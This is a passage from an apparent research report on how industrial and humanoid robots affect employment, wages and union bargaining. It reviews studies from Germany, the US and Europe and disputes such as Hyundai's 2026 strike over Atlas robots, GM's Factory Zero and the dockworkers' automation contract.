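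*New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand* (Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri, 2022) deals better with the problem that growing firms buy more machines. It uses a Finnish government programme whose subsidies led manufacturers to invest sharply more in technology. Employment rose and the mix of skills stayed the same. The firms mostly used the new equipment to make new kinds of product, instead of making the old ones with fewer people. The subsidies covered advanced technologies in general, not just robots.

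| Study | Place and period | What it compares | Result for jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | United States, 1990–2007 | 722 commuting zones | Six fewer per robot locally, 3.3 nationally |
| Dauth and colleagues | Germany, 1994–2014 | 402 regions | 1.7 fewer per robot in manufacturing, offset in services |
| Graetz and Michaels | 17 countries, 1993–2007 | Industries | No significant change in total; lower low-skilled share |
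| Adachi and colleagues | Japan, 1978–2017 | Industries, through robot prices | More jobs as robots became cheaper |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | France, 2010–2015 | Firms | Gains at adopters, larger losses elsewhere |
| VoxEU | Spain | Firms | Gains at adopters, losses elsewhere |
| *Robots and Work* | United States, 2010–2022 | Plants | 15 per cent more at adopters, little change by industry |
| Hirvonen and colleagues | Finland | Firms, through subsidies | More jobs, same skills |

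### Dismissals and missing recruits

A factory can cut jobs by dismissing people or by not replacing those who leave. Acemoglu and Restrepo could not distinguish the two using regional totals, but Dauth and colleagues could, because German social security records follow each worker from job to job.

Workers in German regions more exposed to robots were more likely to be at their original plant twenty years later. Those who left found it harder to get another factory job, so the two effects partly offset each other. About half of the net loss of manufacturing jobs came from young people who started work after 1994 and never took a factory job. Another 30 per cent came from fewer people moving into manufacturing from other industries, other regions or unemployment. Only about a sixth came from people who had been in manufacturing at the start.

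Workers spent three quarters of their additional time with their original employer in a new occupation at the same plant, typically one that paid better and involved less routine work. Workers whose plants kept them earned more as a result, while those who had to change plant or leave manufacturing suffered lasting losses. These gains and losses largely offset each other, so the average effect on earnings was close to zero. The effect on retention was about twice as large where more workers belonged to unions.

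For young people the outcome is less clear. Those in regions more exposed to robots were more likely to go to university, less likely to finish an apprenticeship, and more likely to start out in services. Dauth and colleagues think this group may even have gained in the long run. A union, however, loses potential members when a plant doesn't hire them.

Hiring fewer people lets a plant avoid dismissals only if robots take over jobs slowly. A plant that loses 5 per cent of its staff each year to retirement and resignation, and replaces none of them, can cut a fifth of its jobs in a little over four years. If robots took over the same fifth within a year, the plant would have to dismiss about 15 per cent of its workforce or pay people to leave.

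Robots can also affect workers' health. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues found about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers for each standard deviation increase in robot exposure in the United States, but also more deaths from drugs and alcohol and more mental health problems in exposed areas. In Germany they found less physical strain and no clear effect on mental health, which fits the lower risk of job loss there.

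### Labour shortages

Research on ageing supports part of the makers' argument that humanoids will fill jobs nobody wants. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that demographic change explains much of the difference in robot use between countries. Germany, Japan and South Korea are ageing quickly and short of the middle-aged people who do most production work, so they have developed and installed more robots.

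Countries with ageing workforces have also exported robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo based their estimates for the United States on robot use in European industries, which had adopted the machines largely because their workforces were ageing. In the United States, which was ageing more slowly, the same technology was associated with job losses and lower wages. A humanoid designed to relieve a labour shortage in Korea could likewise displace workers in a country that has no shortage.

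German factories seem to have recruited fewer young people because firms wanted fewer workers, rather than because young people didn't want the work, as the makers' argument might suggest. As a rough test, if firms had been unable to find people, factory wages should have risen faster in regions more exposed to robots. Dauth and colleagues estimate that they rose slightly more slowly, though the estimate is imprecise and average pay also shifts when the mix of workers changes.

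Labour shortages also rise and fall. American manufacturers had about a million unfilled jobs at the peak in 2022 and roughly 400,000 during 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In surveys cited by Roland Berger, German manufacturers still report difficulty hiring. Employers could fill some of these jobs by raising pay, but they can use robots instead.

The argument that robots fill empty positions is more convincing for night shifts, because Biddle and Hamermesh found that people have become less willing to work them. A robot on a night shift is therefore more likely to do work that would otherwise go undone. A plant can support its claim by publishing its vacancies and headcount for each shift before and after the robots arrive. If the robots filled empty positions, vacancies should fall and headcount should not.

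### How far the results apply to humanoids

Earlier robots did a narrow set of jobs. Graetz (2015), in *Robots at Work*, lists picking and placing, painting and welding among them, and says that the paper is not about service robots. Fixed arms needed new lines or cells and left people the tasks that called for flexible hands, such as loading parts from mixed racks. Humanoid makers want their robots to do those tasks. A welder could move to loading when the arms arrived, but that option would disappear if humanoids did the loading.

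German workers mostly kept their jobs by moving into less routine occupations, often with more planning or technical work, and a humanoid that carries parts would not replace workers in those occupations. But there may not be enough of these jobs for everyone, and loaders may find them harder to get than skilled machinists would. The German service jobs that made up for the lost factory jobs included cleaning and security, which general-purpose robots could also do if they improve. Warehouses, another common source of work for people without degrees, are already among the first customers for humanoids.

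Each humanoid would probably replace fewer people than a fixed arm does. On three shifts, the robot in the worked example above does the work of about one and a half people, half of what Acemoglu and Restrepo assume for industrial robots. In their model, job losses per robot are proportional to the number of workers it replaces if the cost saving is the same, so their national estimate would fall from 3.3 jobs per robot to about 1.7. Multiplying a forecast of humanoid shipments by 3.3 or by six is therefore likely to overstate the losses.

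The size of the cost saving matters just as much. The model predicts that robots take jobs and create little new demand when the saving is small, but a large saving can raise employment overall by making goods cheaper. The humanoid in the example saves 38 per cent of the cost of a $45-an-hour worker on three shifts, but only about 9 per cent at the price Agility charges. Expensive, mediocre humanoids would therefore be worse for workers, per job replaced, than cheap, capable ones, although few firms would buy the expensive ones without a subsidy or a strategic reason.

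Factories could adopt humanoids faster than they adopted earlier robots. A shortage of local integrators slowed the installation of earlier robots and kept some of the gains from reaching firms and customers. If humanoids need less integration, more of the savings could go into lower prices, but plants would also have less time to reduce staff through retirement. So far the numbers are small. American industry added about 120,000 robots between 1993 and 2007. If IDC's forecast for 2030 is right and manufacturing still takes 13 per cent of humanoids, about 66,000 would go to factories worldwide that year. A single plant could change quickly long before any effect appeared in national employment figures.

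Job gains at early adopters are a poor guide to what happens when humanoids are common. The French and Spanish firms grew partly by taking customers from rivals, which works only while the rivals lack robots. Renting could bring humanoids to small manufacturers that never bought a robot arm. If every firm in an industry has them, nobody gains market share, and employment rises only if lower prices bring in enough new customers. The Finnish results may apply least to humanoids, because those firms used technology to make new products, while humanoid makers promise that the same station will keep doing the same job.

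None of these studies separates day jobs from night jobs, so they don't estimate the effect of using robots on the night shift. Robots would replace night workers at a plant that already runs at night. A plant that now closes in the evening would lose no workers at first, and might hire more people by day to supply the robots and ship the extra output. Its competitors would then have to match its prices or lose sales, and their workers could lose their jobs as a result.

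## Studies of robots in unionised workplaces

In theory, a strong union can discourage a firm from buying robots, because the union could demand a share of the returns once they are installed, a problem known as hold-up. It can also encourage the firm to buy more robots so that it depends on fewer workers. Several studies have tested which of these happens, and others have looked at whether workers do better if they have a union or a works council when the robots arrive. A works council, as in Germany, is a body that a plant's employees elect, with legal rights to information and a say in company decisions.

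Simply comparing plants with and without a works council is misleading, because large plants are more likely to have both councils and robots. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, report that in 2015, 9 per cent of German workers in plants with 5 to 50 employees had a works council, compared with 89 per cent in plants with more than 500. Of the plants that first used robots between 2015 and 2018, 43 per cent had a council, compared with 24 per cent of manufacturers that never used any.

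This gap disappeared when Findeisen and colleagues compared about 11,900 plants and allowed for size, industry, founding year and the share of highly qualified staff. About 1.6 per cent of these plants became robot users. The rate was 0.4 percentage points lower in plants with a council, well within the margin of error. That margin is wide enough that councils could have cut the adoption rate by three quarters or raised it by a quarter.

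### Whether unions slow the adoption of robots

In *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023) found from a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces that those with a union or works council were more likely to use robots and digital tools such as data analytics. This seemed to be because employee representatives influenced training, working time and the organisation of work.

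The link with robots came from industries where many people do unpleasant, physically demanding work. Similarly, Genz and colleagues (2019), as summarised by Belloc and colleagues, found that works councils in Germany reduced the use of digital technology in general but increased it in plants with many physically demanding jobs. Employee representatives may therefore accept humanoids more readily for heavy lifting than for lighter work.

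A single survey can't show whether representation leads firms to adopt robots or something else leads to both, so Belloc and colleagues also studied Italy, where workers may set up a representative body in firms with more than 15 employees. Firms just above that limit probably differ little from those just below it. Just above the limit, representation raised the share of firms investing in digital tools by 6 percentage points but had no clear effect on robots. Training also increased, while hiring, departures and the mix of staff did not change. This design tests cause and effect better than any other study of adoption, but some of its results depended on the method. It also covers only firms of about 15 people, which probably buy few robots.

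Hold-up should matter most where equipment is hard to resell. Presidente (2022), in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, used this prediction to test whether firms buy robots to avoid hold-up. The study covers 18 industries in 35 OECD countries from 1993 to 2015, and ranks the industries by how rarely American firms bought second-hand equipment in 1994. Such purchases were rarest in cars and chemicals and most common in construction. If firms buy robots to avoid hold-up, strong labour rights should be associated with more robots in car plants, and the association should be weaker in construction.

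The data fit this prediction. Going from the weakest to the strongest labour institutions was associated with an extra 0.2 to 0.4 robots installed a year per thousand workers in industries with sunk costs one standard deviation above average, on top of any difference in an average industry. This is a large effect, since the average industry installed about 0.5 a year. Presidente compared industries within the same country and year, so a country's general wealth or welfare system cannot explain the result.

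The statistical evidence is weaker than the size of the result suggests. The result held for employee representation, but was only weakly significant for constitutional labour rights and the share of workers covered by union agreements. Union membership had no clear effect, possibly because agreements can cover far more people than belong to a union, as in France and Spain.

Presidente also found that total investment per worker was about a quarter lower in industries with high sunk costs if the constitution protected labour rights. Most equipment needs workers, so a firm that buys it remains exposed to hold-up. In this account, robots avoid the problem because they replace workers and the firm can reprogram or resell them. The assumption that robots are easy to reuse or resell overlooks integration costs, so it would suit humanoids better than the fixed arms in the data, if humanoids really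 need little integration.

Presidente's data cover whole industries and do not rule out other explanations. *Conflict or cooperation?*, a study of 25 OECD countries from 1993 to 2017, found more robots per worker where institutions encourage employers and workers to cooperate. Countries with strong labour rights often have such institutions, and firms there may install robots because workers accept them, not to escape workers' demands.

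Strikes should help to separate these explanations, since a firm trying to escape its workers would automate most after conflict. Presidente found that robots spread faster between 1995 and 2013 in countries and industries that had had more strikes before 1995. But Belloc and colleagues found no sign that past strikes explained the link between representation and robots. *The robots strike back?* (2026), which covers 14 European countries between 1992 and 2017, may explain the disagreement. It found no conclusive direct link between strikes and robots overall. Strikes were associated with more automation where industrial relations were lightly regulated, and with slower automation where they were more regulated and cooperative. If this pattern holds outside Europe, a strike over humanoids might speed up their adoption in an American plant and delay it in a German one.

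### What works councils change for workers

Findeisen and colleagues linked a survey of German plants to social security records to find out what happens to workers after robots arrive. They followed 17,721 production workers in 718 plants from four years before the first robot until three years after. All were aged 25 to 60 and had been at their plant for at least two years. The researchers paired each worker in a plant that adopted robots with one in a plant that never did. The two had the same sex, type of job and industry, and similar pay, experience and plant size. Either both plants had a works council or neither did.

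Findeisen and colleagues estimated the effect of robots separately for plants with and without a works council, and compared the two. This removes any constant difference between the groups, such as councils being more common at well-run firms that always keep their staff longer. The comparison would still mislead if robots came with other changes, such as an expansion, more often in one group than in the other. When the researchers controlled for plant size and for investment in buildings and computing, the effect on whether workers stayed remained but was estimated less precisely.

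| Group | Plants with a works council compared with plants without one, when robots arrive |
|---|---|
| Production workers with at least two years at the plant | About 4 percentage points more likely to stay |
| Production workers aged 55 to 60 | About 2 points more likely to have a job anywhere |
| Routine manual workers who stay | Pay about 3.5 per cent higher |
| Staff outside production | Smaller gains in earnings |
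| New recruits | About seven fewer hires in half a year, where the average plant hired 14 |

Councils prevented pay cuts for routine manual workers, whose pay stayed level in plants with a council and fell in those without. Older workers had the most to lose from robots. Three years after robots arrived at a plant without a council, older workers were about 3 percentage points less likely to have any job, while younger workers who left generally found new work.

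Councils helped workers keep their jobs only where employers could easily find replacements. Where labour was scarce, plants kept their workers with or without a council. A manager who can't fill the night shift has little reason to dismiss the people who already work it. If a plant has the labour shortage that makers of humanoids point to, its current workers need less protection. They would need more in a recession or in a region with high unemployment.

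Plants with a council also trained more people. Around the time the robots arrived, the share of staff in training was about 15 percentage points higher than in other plants, up from 5 points higher before. Plants with a council bought no more robots per worker, but they kept a larger share of them behind fences, and fenced robots are usually faster and more powerful. After adoption, value added per worker was about 30 per cent higher than in plants without a council. These figures, like the one for recruits, come from simpler comparisons of a few hundred plants at most and do not show that councils caused the differences. The productivity gap may have existed before the robots arrived, when it was estimated, very imprecisely, at about 12 per cent.

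If humanoids spread to small German plants, most workers there will not have this protection, because few of those plants have a works council.

### Who may pay for the protection

Total employment changed by about the same amount in plants that adopted robots, with or without a works council, so plants that kept more of their existing workers must have hired fewer new ones. Some of the difference in hiring may predate the robots, because plants with a council already hired somewhat fewer people, though that gap was not statistically clear. In a separate summary of the research, Findeisen and colleagues add that councils limited the earnings gains of staff outside production. Managers and engineers therefore seem to bear part of the cost, which they can probably afford better than people looking for a first job.

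Agency and subcontracted workers may also be harmed, but the German study can't detect this. It covers only people with at least two years at the plant, and agency staff are employees of the agency. A plant could protect all its own workers by sending agency workers away when the robots arrive, and the records would show no dismissals at the plant.

There is evidence of the same division between countries. Haapanala, Marx and Parolin compared groups of workers in 27 European countries and the United States between 1998 and 2019 in *Robots and unions*. When robot use rose, industrial employment of young people and of people with only lower secondary education fell more in countries with higher union membership, while unemployment fell more in countries with low membership. In the working-paper version, they found that as robots spread, unemployment among low-educated workers stayed constant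 in strongly unionised countries and fell in weakly unionised ones, where it had started higher.

Strongly unionised countries also differ from others in schooling, welfare benefits and labour law, so unions may not be the cause. Young people are not necessarily worse off when fewer of them work in industry, since some may go to university instead, as in the German regions that Dauth and colleagues studied. The loss is clearer for people with little schooling, who have fewer alternatives.

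### Whether robots weaken unions

Robots could also affect unions. Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025), in *Robots Replacing Trade Unions*, estimated union membership by region and industry in 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018, using a large social survey and census data. Strong unions might lead firms to automate, which would hide part of any loss of members, so the researchers predicted each region's exposure to robots from worldwide advances in computing instead of actual robot purchases.

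Union membership fell more in regions with greater exposure to robots. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered the share of workers in unions by about 0.18 percentage points. Agnolin and colleagues consider this substantial because it is about a third of the variation left after they account for regional differences and national trends. But membership in the countries studied fell by about 0.38 points a year on average, so the effect equals roughly half a year's decline.

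The fall in unionisation came mostly from jobs moving out of highly unionised industries, such as cars, into logistics and personal services, where unions are weaker. Within industries, robots had no clear effect on the share of workers in a union, although that test was less reliable. Agnolin and colleagues suggest that this is because plants that adopt robots shrink mainly by hiring less, and recruits are less likely to be members than existing workers. A union can therefore keep its share of a shrinking workforce.

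Haapanala, Parolin and Marx (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Blame the Robots?*, using much of the same survey data. They studied 18 European countries and the United States between 2002 and 2018, and found no significant link between a worker's exposure to automation and changes in union membership. The decline of routine factory work slightly slowed the overall fall in membership, because occupations such as teaching and nursing are now among the most unionised. Both results could be right if robots move factory workers into weakly unionised services while other causes expand schools and hospitals. Agnolin and colleagues' method isolates the effect of robots better, but that effect is small enough that a broader comparison could miss it.

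According to Agnolin and colleagues, Balcazar found that US congressional districts with more robots had lower union membership and legislators who were less responsive to unions' interests. It is less clear whether robots reduce strikes, because researchers have mostly studied whether strikes lead to robot adoption.

### How the results fit the bargaining models

Presidente's result for total investment agrees with hold-up theory. Cross-country evidence gives some support to the idea that firms buy robots to escape hold-up, but evidence from German plants gives none, because works councils there made no clear difference to robot adoption. They are a weak test of the theory, though, because they can't bargain directly over wages.

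The O-ring models predict higher pay beside good robots with or without a union. They may fit staff outside production, whose earnings rose more in plants without a council, but they do not fit production workers. Younger workers and those in less routine jobs saw no clear change in pay in either kind of plant, and routine workers lost pay in plants without a council. These results are closer to the Nash model. Councils mattered only where replacements were easy to find, which also suggests that the firm's alternatives are the deciding factor.

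None of these plant studies directly measures the threat of automation, because they record only the robots that firms installed, not those managers mentioned in wage talks. A plant that won lower pay by threatening to buy robots but never bought any would count as a plant without robots, so its workers could be in the comparison group. If such threats are common, the German study understates how much pay workers lose to robots.

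## Disputes, agreements and law on robots at work

Reports of disputes suggest that humanoid robots can become an issue in wage talks before a plant has any. The best-documented case is Hyundai Motor, South Korea's largest carmaker. Its workers struck in the summer of 2026 with humanoids among their concerns, although the company had set no date for using them in Korea.

### Hyundai's plan and the union's answer

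In January 2026 Hyundai Motor Group presented the production version of Boston Dynamics' Atlas. According to *第一场“人类大战人形机器人”，发生在汽车工厂* (2026), published by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, Atlas will put parts into assembly order at the group's Metaplant in Georgia from 2028 and will also fit some components from about 2030. *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026) reports the dispute alongside two plans announced in May, one for 25,000 Atlas robots in all and one by Hyundai's affiliate Kia to use them in its American factories from 2029.

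On two shifts, a robot like the one in the example above does about one person's work. At that rate, 25,000 robots would do as much work as nearly two thirds of the 40,000 members of Hyundai's Korean union, although the group would spread the robots over plants in several countries.

Even without a date for Korea, the union fears that production, investment and hiring will move from there to Hyundai's Metaplant in Georgia. The plant opened with about 750 robots and 1,450 employees, or one robot for every two people, compared with about one for every seven at a conventional car plant. Hyundai wants it to be able to build 500,000 cars a year by 2028.

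In an internal paper that January, the union declared that no robot with new technology would enter the workplace without an agreement between the two sides. According to 虎嗅网, the union wanted a formal right to negotiate jobs, pay and transfers before robots arrived, not a permanent ban. Its members were already familiar with robots, because Korean manufacturers have about 1,220 industrial robots per 10,000 employees, the highest ratio of any country. Humanoids worried them because the machines might do the work that fixed arms had left to people.

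### Sixty hours of strikes

Pay talks began on 6 May. The union asked for a monthly base pay rise of 149,600 won (about $108), a bonus equal to 30 per cent of the previous year's net profit, and a retirement age of 65 instead of 60. It also asked for "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI".

On 24 June the members voted for a strike. Lee reports that more than 86 per cent were in favour, while Stan (2026), in *Hyundai robot strike*, gives 92 per cent. The lower figure is probably the share of all members and the higher one the share of votes cast, which would mean that about 93 per cent of members voted. The next day a state mediation committee suspended its work on the dispute, which gave the union the legal right to strike.

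Hyundai workers on both shifts went home two hours early on 13, 14 and 15 July. Hyundai was then offering 89,000 won more a month, a bonus of 350 per cent of monthly pay plus 10 million won, and 15 shares in the company. By 21 August the union had struck 15 times, for 60 hours in all (최, 2026, *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원*). On the last day both shifts stayed out for the full eight hours, in the union's first full strike since 2016.

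Each strike stopped both shifts, so the lines stood still for 120 hours. Industry sources put the loss at about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won ($1.7 billion) in sales, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). Lee's *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026), in the same newspaper, gives the company's estimate of lost sales as more than 1 trillion won. The higher estimate equals 460 cars per hour of stoppage, so it seems to include every car Hyundai would have built in that time, even though overtime can recover some of them.

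The lines stopped even though Korean factories have more robots per worker than those in any other country. Hyundai's existing robots do a large share of the work but cannot run a plant without people. Bargaining theory predicts that automation leaves the remaining workers' power intact in this situation. Humanoids would change this only if they took over the stations between the fixed robots.

The two sides reached a tentative deal on 25 August, after 111 days. It raised base pay by 100,000 won a month, or 4.1 per cent, and added a bonus of 400 per cent of monthly pay plus 12.7 million won (about $9,200) and 15 shares. On 31 August, 31,166 of the 39,638 members voted, and 61.55 per cent of those voting approved the deal. That was 48.4 per cent of all members, well below the 86 per cent who had supported a strike in June.

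### Whether robots caused the strike

Yoo (2026), in *S. Korea*, described the strike as the first over the introduction of Atlas, and the Wall Street Journal called it the car industry's first stoppage to address humanoids. In July, Hyundai denied that the strike was about robots. According to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*, the company said the union's demands concerned pay, bonuses and retirement, and that possible use of robots in Korea was not part of the talks.

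The denial is hard to accept in full. The union had put AI on its list of demands, and one of its negotiators, Byun Jun-hwan, told the Journal that "we have to prepare to ensure there are safeguards in place". Lee names robotics as one of the issues that delayed the deal. But Hyundai had no plan for robots in Korea to negotiate about, and the dispute had several ordinary causes. Members of Hyundai's union wanted more money, and chip workers at Samsung and SK Hynix had just won very large bonuses.

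The changes in Hyundai's offer during the strikes support the company's account more than the headlines do. Between mid-July and late August, Hyundai raised its offer on base pay, the percentage bonus and the cash payment. Its final promise on robots went little further than its July announcement that it would discuss any use of Atlas beyond Georgia with workers' representatives. Either the strikers cared mainly about money, or Hyundai was willing to concede more on pay than on robots.

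### Why the union wanted a monthly salary

Hyundai has paid its production workers mainly by the hour for about 60 years. The union asked for a fixed monthly salary because robots can reduce overtime long before they replace anyone. Korean law requires at least 50 per cent extra for overtime, so a person who works 40 ordinary hours and 8 hours of overtime earns 52 hours' pay. If robots take over the overtime, that person works a sixth fewer hours and earns 23 per cent less. The same minimum premium applies to work between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., the hours that robot makers most want to cover.

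A monthly salary would move this risk to the company, because cutting hours would no longer lower its wage bill. The company could then profit from a robot only by employing fewer people or making more cars. A salary therefore protects workers' income but gives the company more reason to cut jobs, so it works best with a job guarantee. On 8 July the two sides reportedly agreed to commission a study of a full monthly salary (황, 2026, *현대차 노사, '시급제→월급제' 임금체계 개편 검토*).

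The demand for later retirement follows similar reasoning. Pearl (2026), in *A South Korean Labor Union Is in Revolt Over Robots*, points out that Hyundai could shrink its workforce by not replacing people who retire, and that a higher retirement age would slow this. If the age rose from 60 to 65 all at once, hardly anyone would retire for five years. If that happened around 2028, Hyundai would have few vacancies for robots to fill during Atlas's first years. Dauth and colleagues found that German plants also cut jobs by not replacing workers who left.

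### What the union got on robots

| What the union sought | What it got |
|---|---|
| No new robots without its agreement | Information about new projects, and talks about jobs when Hyundai starts new businesses |
| Guaranteed employment as AI arrives | No guarantee, but 500 new technical workers: 200 in late 2027 and 300 in 2028 |
| Fixed monthly pay | A study |
| Retirement at 65 | Retirement at 65 if parliament changes the law |
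| A higher regular bonus | Postponed to the 2027 talks |
| 149,600 won more base pay | 100,000 won |

The wording on robots is general. Hyundai said the two sides would share information on new projects "transparently" and respond together to changes in the industry. Reuters, which saw the text, reported a commitment to discuss employment when the company rolls out new businesses (AsiaOne, *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes*, 2026). In return, the union accepted that physical AI, meaning AI that controls machines, is essential to the company's future. Hyundai also dropped ten damages claims and asset seizures against the union (최, *현대차, 임협 111일만에 잠정합의⋯성과금 400%+1270만원*, 2026).

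권 and 황 (2026), in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, present the result as a fair exchange, in which the union let Hyundai go ahead with automation in return for new hiring and more secure jobs. On this reading, the union also gained a channel for hearing about robots early, which helps it bargain over the company's plans. The union will bargain again in 2027, before Atlas starts work even in Georgia.

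World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers' union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026) describes the same deal as a defeat. The site is generally hostile to the leaders of established unions, but it supports its case with figures. It reports that Hyundai has cut nearly 10,000 jobs over the past decade and has promised 500 hires, none of whom will start before the second half of 2027. A rough calculation also suggests that the promised hiring is small. If 40,000 workers were spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 60, about 1,100 would retire each year, while the deal adds about 250 a year over two years. The company is also rebuilding part of its Ulsan complex and has to move many workers, so it may have needed some of the recruits anyway.

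Pearl offers a third view, that the union was negotiating the terms of its defeat before any fight had begun. If Atlas disappoints in Georgia, the union will have used up bargaining power on a threat that never materialised. But the robots may work well by 2028, and a union that waited until then would face a company with a much better alternative to reaching a deal.

Kia's union reached a tentative deal on the same day as Hyundai's, without striking. According to 홍 (2026), in *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'*, the deal included the same 100,000 won rise and a separate accord in which the two sides promised to respond together to industrial change and to work towards secure jobs. Hyundai's workers struck for 60 hours and won a promise on robots that was about as strong. Kia may have copied its affiliate's terms, in which case its workers benefited from a strike they didn't join.

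### Whether Korean workers may strike over robots

South Korea's amended union law, known as the Yellow Envelope Act, took effect on 10 March 2026. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *고용노동부 ‘경영성과급 등 노동쟁의 대상 시행지침’ 발표* (2026), a lawful labour dispute can now concern business decisions that affect working conditions. Buying robots would seem to be such a decision.

The labour ministry has interpreted it more narrowly. In a guideline of 3 September, nine days after the Hyundai deal, the ministry said that employers need not bargain over the decision to adopt AI or automated equipment, but must bargain over its effects once a change in working conditions is objectively foreseeable. The lawyer 김 (2026), in *AI 도입, 노조와 어디까지 교섭해야 하나*, explains that a possibility of job changes is not enough. The duty begins when, for example, the company is drawing up a staffing plan or has announced transfers.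 If automation reduces three shifts to two, the union can bargain over the new shifts but not over the decision to automate.

Under this guideline, Hyundai need not negotiate over the union's January demand that no robot enter without its agreement. Hyundai had also not published any Korean staffing plan for Atlas that would have triggered talks about effects. A strike over robots alone would therefore have been legally risky. Korean courts judge a strike with several aims by its main one, and a strike mainly about pay is lawful. A union that wants to strike over robots that have not arrived thus has good reason to add a wage claim, which makes it hard to tell afterwards how much the robots mattered.

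The guideline also makes Hyundai's promise to share information more valuable than its wording suggests. Talks about the effects of a company's plans become compulsory only once the plans are concrete, and a union that sees the plans can tell when that happens. But a company could avoid writing a staffing plan until the robots are ready to start.

Unions and employers both object to the ministry's guideline. The Federation of Korean Trade Unions wants it withdrawn and argues that a guideline cannot restrict constitutional rights, according to 박 (2026), in *'N% 성과급' 파업 대상 제외했지만…노동계·경제계 모두 "불만"*. Employers object that a union could still delay a new factory by striking over transfers. 신 (2026), in *'N% 성과급' 쟁의 대상서 제외···재계 "배치전환 우려 여전"*, adds that the guideline's legal force is in dispute. Courts will make the final decision, and may interpret the phrase about business decisions more broadly.

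Korea's new law also requires companies to bargain with workers they do not employ but whose working conditions they control. If a carmaker's software sets the tasks and hours of a subcontractor's staff, the carmaker may have to negotiate with them. This could matter a good deal when factories introduce robots, because studies of German works councils could not track subcontracted and agency workers.

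### Factory Zero and the jobs bank

The clearest recent dispute in the United States is over collaborative robots (cobots) at General Motors' Factory Zero in Detroit. GM installed about 50 of them to help attach body panels after laying off more than 1,000 people at the plant. James Cotton, who leads the local branch of the United Auto Workers (UAW), said the machines were taking his members' jobs, and the union filed grievances, according to Carscoops' *GM Added 50 Robots To A Plant Where It Just Laid Off*. GM said the cobots improve safety and ergonomics and keep the plant flexible.

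The cobots cannot explain the layoffs. Factory Zero builds only electric vehicles, and GM cut shifts and paused production there because sales fell short of its plans. Even if each of the 50 cobots did one person's work on two shifts, they would account for 100 jobs, a tenth of the total. They may still reduce employment later. If sales recover and GM calls people back, it will need fewer of them for the same output. Those it doesn't recall will have lost their jobs partly to robots, but no count of robot layoffs will include them.

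Factory Zero is the former Hamtramck plant, where GM's new robots disrupted production in the 1980s. The UAW had won protection against such machines in its 1984 contract with GM, through a programme known as the jobs bank. Workers with at least a year's service who lost their jobs to new technology, outsourcing or higher productivity kept receiving pay while they waited, trained or did other work. GM promised up to $1 billion for the programme over six years. The original programme did not cover job losses caused by falling sales, which are the reason for the layoffs at Factory Zero.

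That boundary was hard to maintain, because a plant that automates during a slump needs fewer people for both reasons. Later contracts widened the protection, and by 2005 roughly 12,000 people from Detroit's carmakers and the parts maker Delphi were in the banks. The programme became a symbol of waste, and the union gave it up in 2009 when GM and Chrysler needed government loans.

Under a jobs bank, a firm must pay for a robot and keep paying the workers it replaces. This removes most of the gain from the robot until those workers retire or move to vacancies. The bank therefore protects workers best while a company is growing or many of its people are near retirement. It is most expensive in a slump, when the company is least able to pay.

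The UAW has not yet published detailed contract terms for humanoids. At its convention in June 2026, its president, Shawn Fain, called AI and robotics a threat to manufacturing jobs and said that workers should share in the gains, according to Carscoops' *The UAW Says AI Robots Are Coming For Auto Jobs*. The union wants guarantees that higher productivity will not simply mean fewer jobs. Its contract with GM already has a passage on advanced technology, but Marick Masters of Wayne State University thinks the union will have to address that language more forcefully. Its next chance is in 2028, when its contracts with GM, Ford and Stellantis expire. Hyundai plans to start using Atlas in Georgia the same year.

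### Dockworkers and shorter hours

American dockworkers have obtained something close to what Hyundai's union asked for. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents about 45,000 workers at ports on the East and Gulf coasts, struck for three days in October 2024. Employers agreed to raise wages by 62 per cent over six years, and the two sides negotiated over automation for three more months. Members approved the contract in February 2025, and it runs until 2030. It bars fully automated terminals and equipment, and requires employers to agree staffing with the union before they introduce semi-automated machines. According to press reports, it also guarantees an extra union job for each semi-automated crane a port adds.

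A port's customers cannot easily wait or go elsewhere, and its owners cannot move it. A few dockworkers handle cargo worth far more than their wages, which puts them in the same position as Marshall's plasterers. Hyundai can shift production between countries, keep stocks of finished cars and make up some losses with overtime, so its union has less power, even though the union can stop every Korean line. The dockworkers also bargained over a known machine, the semi-automated crane, for which the two sides could count jobs, whereas nobody yet knows how many people a humanoid needs around it.

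In 1978 the German metalworkers' union, IG Metall, struck in part of south-west Germany over the risk that new technology would push skilled workers into lower pay grades, and won pay protection for people whose jobs were downgraded. In 1984, with unemployment high, it struck for about seven weeks to demand a 35-hour week. Employers agreed to an average of 38.5 hours, and the metal industry in western Germany reached 35 hours in 1995.

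In exchange, employers gained more freedom to vary hours between workers and over time. This let a plant run its machines for longer while each person worked less. Humanoids could be used in a similar bargain, covering the unpopular hours while people worked fewer hours for the same weekly pay, if the savings were large enough. In the worked example, a robot at the price Agility charges would save too little to pay for much shorter hours.

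| Bargain | What protects workers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai, 2026 | Information, talks and 500 recruits | No guarantee of jobs and no veto |
| Kia, 2026 | Joint response to industrial change | No specific duty on either side |
| GM and UAW jobs bank, 1984 | Pay for people whom technology displaces | Cost peaks when the company is weakest |
| East and Gulf coast ports, 2025 | Ban on full automation, agreed staffing for the rest | Needs a workplace that cannot move |
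| IG Metall, 1984 | Shorter hours for everyone | Needs large productivity gains |

### Where disputes and robots are found

These cases involve some of the strongest unions in the world, in industries where a short stoppage is very expensive. About 6 per cent of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and most firms that introduce robots have no union to negotiate with.

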